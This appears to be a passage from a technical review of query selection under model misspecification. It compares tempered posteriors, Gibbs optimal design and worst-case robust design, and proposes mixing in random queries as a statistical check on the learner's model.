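The standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.03. When there were outliers, the tempered learner with Gibbs queries clearly beat the ordinary learner, but so did a tempered learner with random queries. With an ω of 0.8, random queries had the lowest error in all three conditions. For preferences, the experiment supports tempering more than the new way of choosing queries. The bottom row also suggests that tempering the update without changing how queries are chosen can be worse than changing neither.

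When the model was right, tempering made predictions worse. In a problem about when to take blood samples, an ω of 0.2 more than doubled the gap between the predicted and true distributions, from 0.11 to 0.26. With outliers, tempering reduced the gap only from 0.52 to 0.50. Weighted score matching, which uses a different loss function, did much better with outliers, but it needs answers on a continuous scale and a differentiable model, so it cannot handle a choice between two options.

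Barlas and colleagues studied only outliers and wrong noise distributions, not models with the wrong shape, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. They also used one fixed learning rate for each problem, and the best value varied. Computing time is another obstacle, since each question in the preference task took about 13 minutes on eight processor cores, compared with 8 minutes for random queries.

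*Gibbs optimal design of experiments* instead averages over answers drawn from a "designer distribution", which should be flexible enough to come close to the truth but need not be useful for inference. For queries, this could be a model that gives every pair its own probability. Barlas and colleagues found that their own criterion performed slightly better than this method on linear regression. However, they used the learner's wrong model as the designer distribution, which removed the flexibility that was supposed to help.

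### Designing against the worst case

Abdulsamad and colleagues treat the choice of queries as a game. The experimenter commits to a probability distribution over queries, and an imaginary opponent, called nature, then changes how answers arise to make them as uninformative as possible. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between nature's answer distribution and the model's, over the queries the experimenter asks, cannot exceed a fixed amount.

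For a version of the game that stops nature from overriding the experimenter's prior, they derive an exact solution. The best query maximises a robust information gain, known as Sibson's α-mutual information, and the matching update is a tilted posterior:

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × P(y | q, w)^α

This is the tempered posterior again, with α in place of ω. It justifies tempering as the correct response to a worst case and ties α to the budget, so that a larger budget means a smaller α. The designer still has to choose either α or the budget.

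The tests used linear regression and an A/B test, which compares the success rates of two options. In 10,000 simulated experiments, the ordinary posterior was overconfident. The tilted posterior was conservative, meaning its intervals contained the true value more often than their stated probability, and choosing queries by the robust criterion made it more conservative still. These tests favor the method because the simulated answers came from the worst case that it assumes.

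Among the values of α tested, queries chosen by the robust criterion gave the best predictions at 0.5 in the regression and at 0.05 in the A/B test. Abdulsamad and colleagues report that these queries consistently beat random ones, which is true for the regression, but in the A/B test random queries were slightly better when α was 0.5 or 1.

Tilting makes the posterior at least as wide as it should be, but it does not improve the limit the posterior converges to. When the posterior is narrow, the robust gain is about α times the ordinary gain, so the ranking of queries stays the same. In the three-option example with log-odds of 1.5, the learner would still stop comparing A with C. The opponent's budget does not help, because it covers only the queries that the learner asks. A model that predicts the neighbouring pairs perfectly uses none of the budget, however wrong it is about A and C.

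### Random queries as a check

None of these methods reliably detects a wrong model. A simple test is to mix in some random target queries, record the learner's prediction before each answer arrives, and compare the predictions with the answers. The learner can still add each answer to the likelihood after scoring the prediction.

The learner that asked the three-option person only about neighbours predicts that the person picks A over C 88% of the time, but the true figure is 62%. The designer could check this prediction by asking about A and C 23 times and raising an alarm if the person picks C six times or more. This check would raise an alarm 92% of the time for this person, compared with a false alarm rate of 4.8% if the model were correct.

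The designer does not know in advance that A and C are the problem. If each check draws one of the three pairs at random, it takes about 69 checks to get 23 that compare A and C. If one query in ten is a check, that means about 690 queries, far more than most people will answer. Pooling answers across people helps if they share the same flaw, since 23 people who each answer 30 queries also supply about 69 checks. It also helps to draw more of the checks from pairs that the learner rarely asks about.

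Smaller errors take more questions to detect. If the learner had asked about the three pairs equally often, it would predict 73% for A and C, and the designer would need about 155 questions about that pair to detect the error as reliably.

The result can be expressed as a Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two models gave to the answers. If the person picks C nine times in 23, the Bayes factor is 62 in favor of a model in which every choice probability for this pair is equally likely, over the learner's 88% prediction. If the prediction is right, the chance that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the designer checks. This avoids the extra false alarms that repeated significance tests cause.

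When the model is right, the checks add few questions. In the detour example, a random question gives about 40% as much information as the best one, so choosing one question in ten at random means asking about 6% more questions to learn the same amount.

Random queries are more useful as a check than as extra data, since making one query in ten random barely improved the three-option learner's prediction for A and C. An analyst can get more out of the same data by weighting each answer by its query's share of the target queries, divided by the probability of selecting that query. With these weights, the learner converges to the best fit for the target queries, provided that the selection probabilities are known and above zero for every target query.
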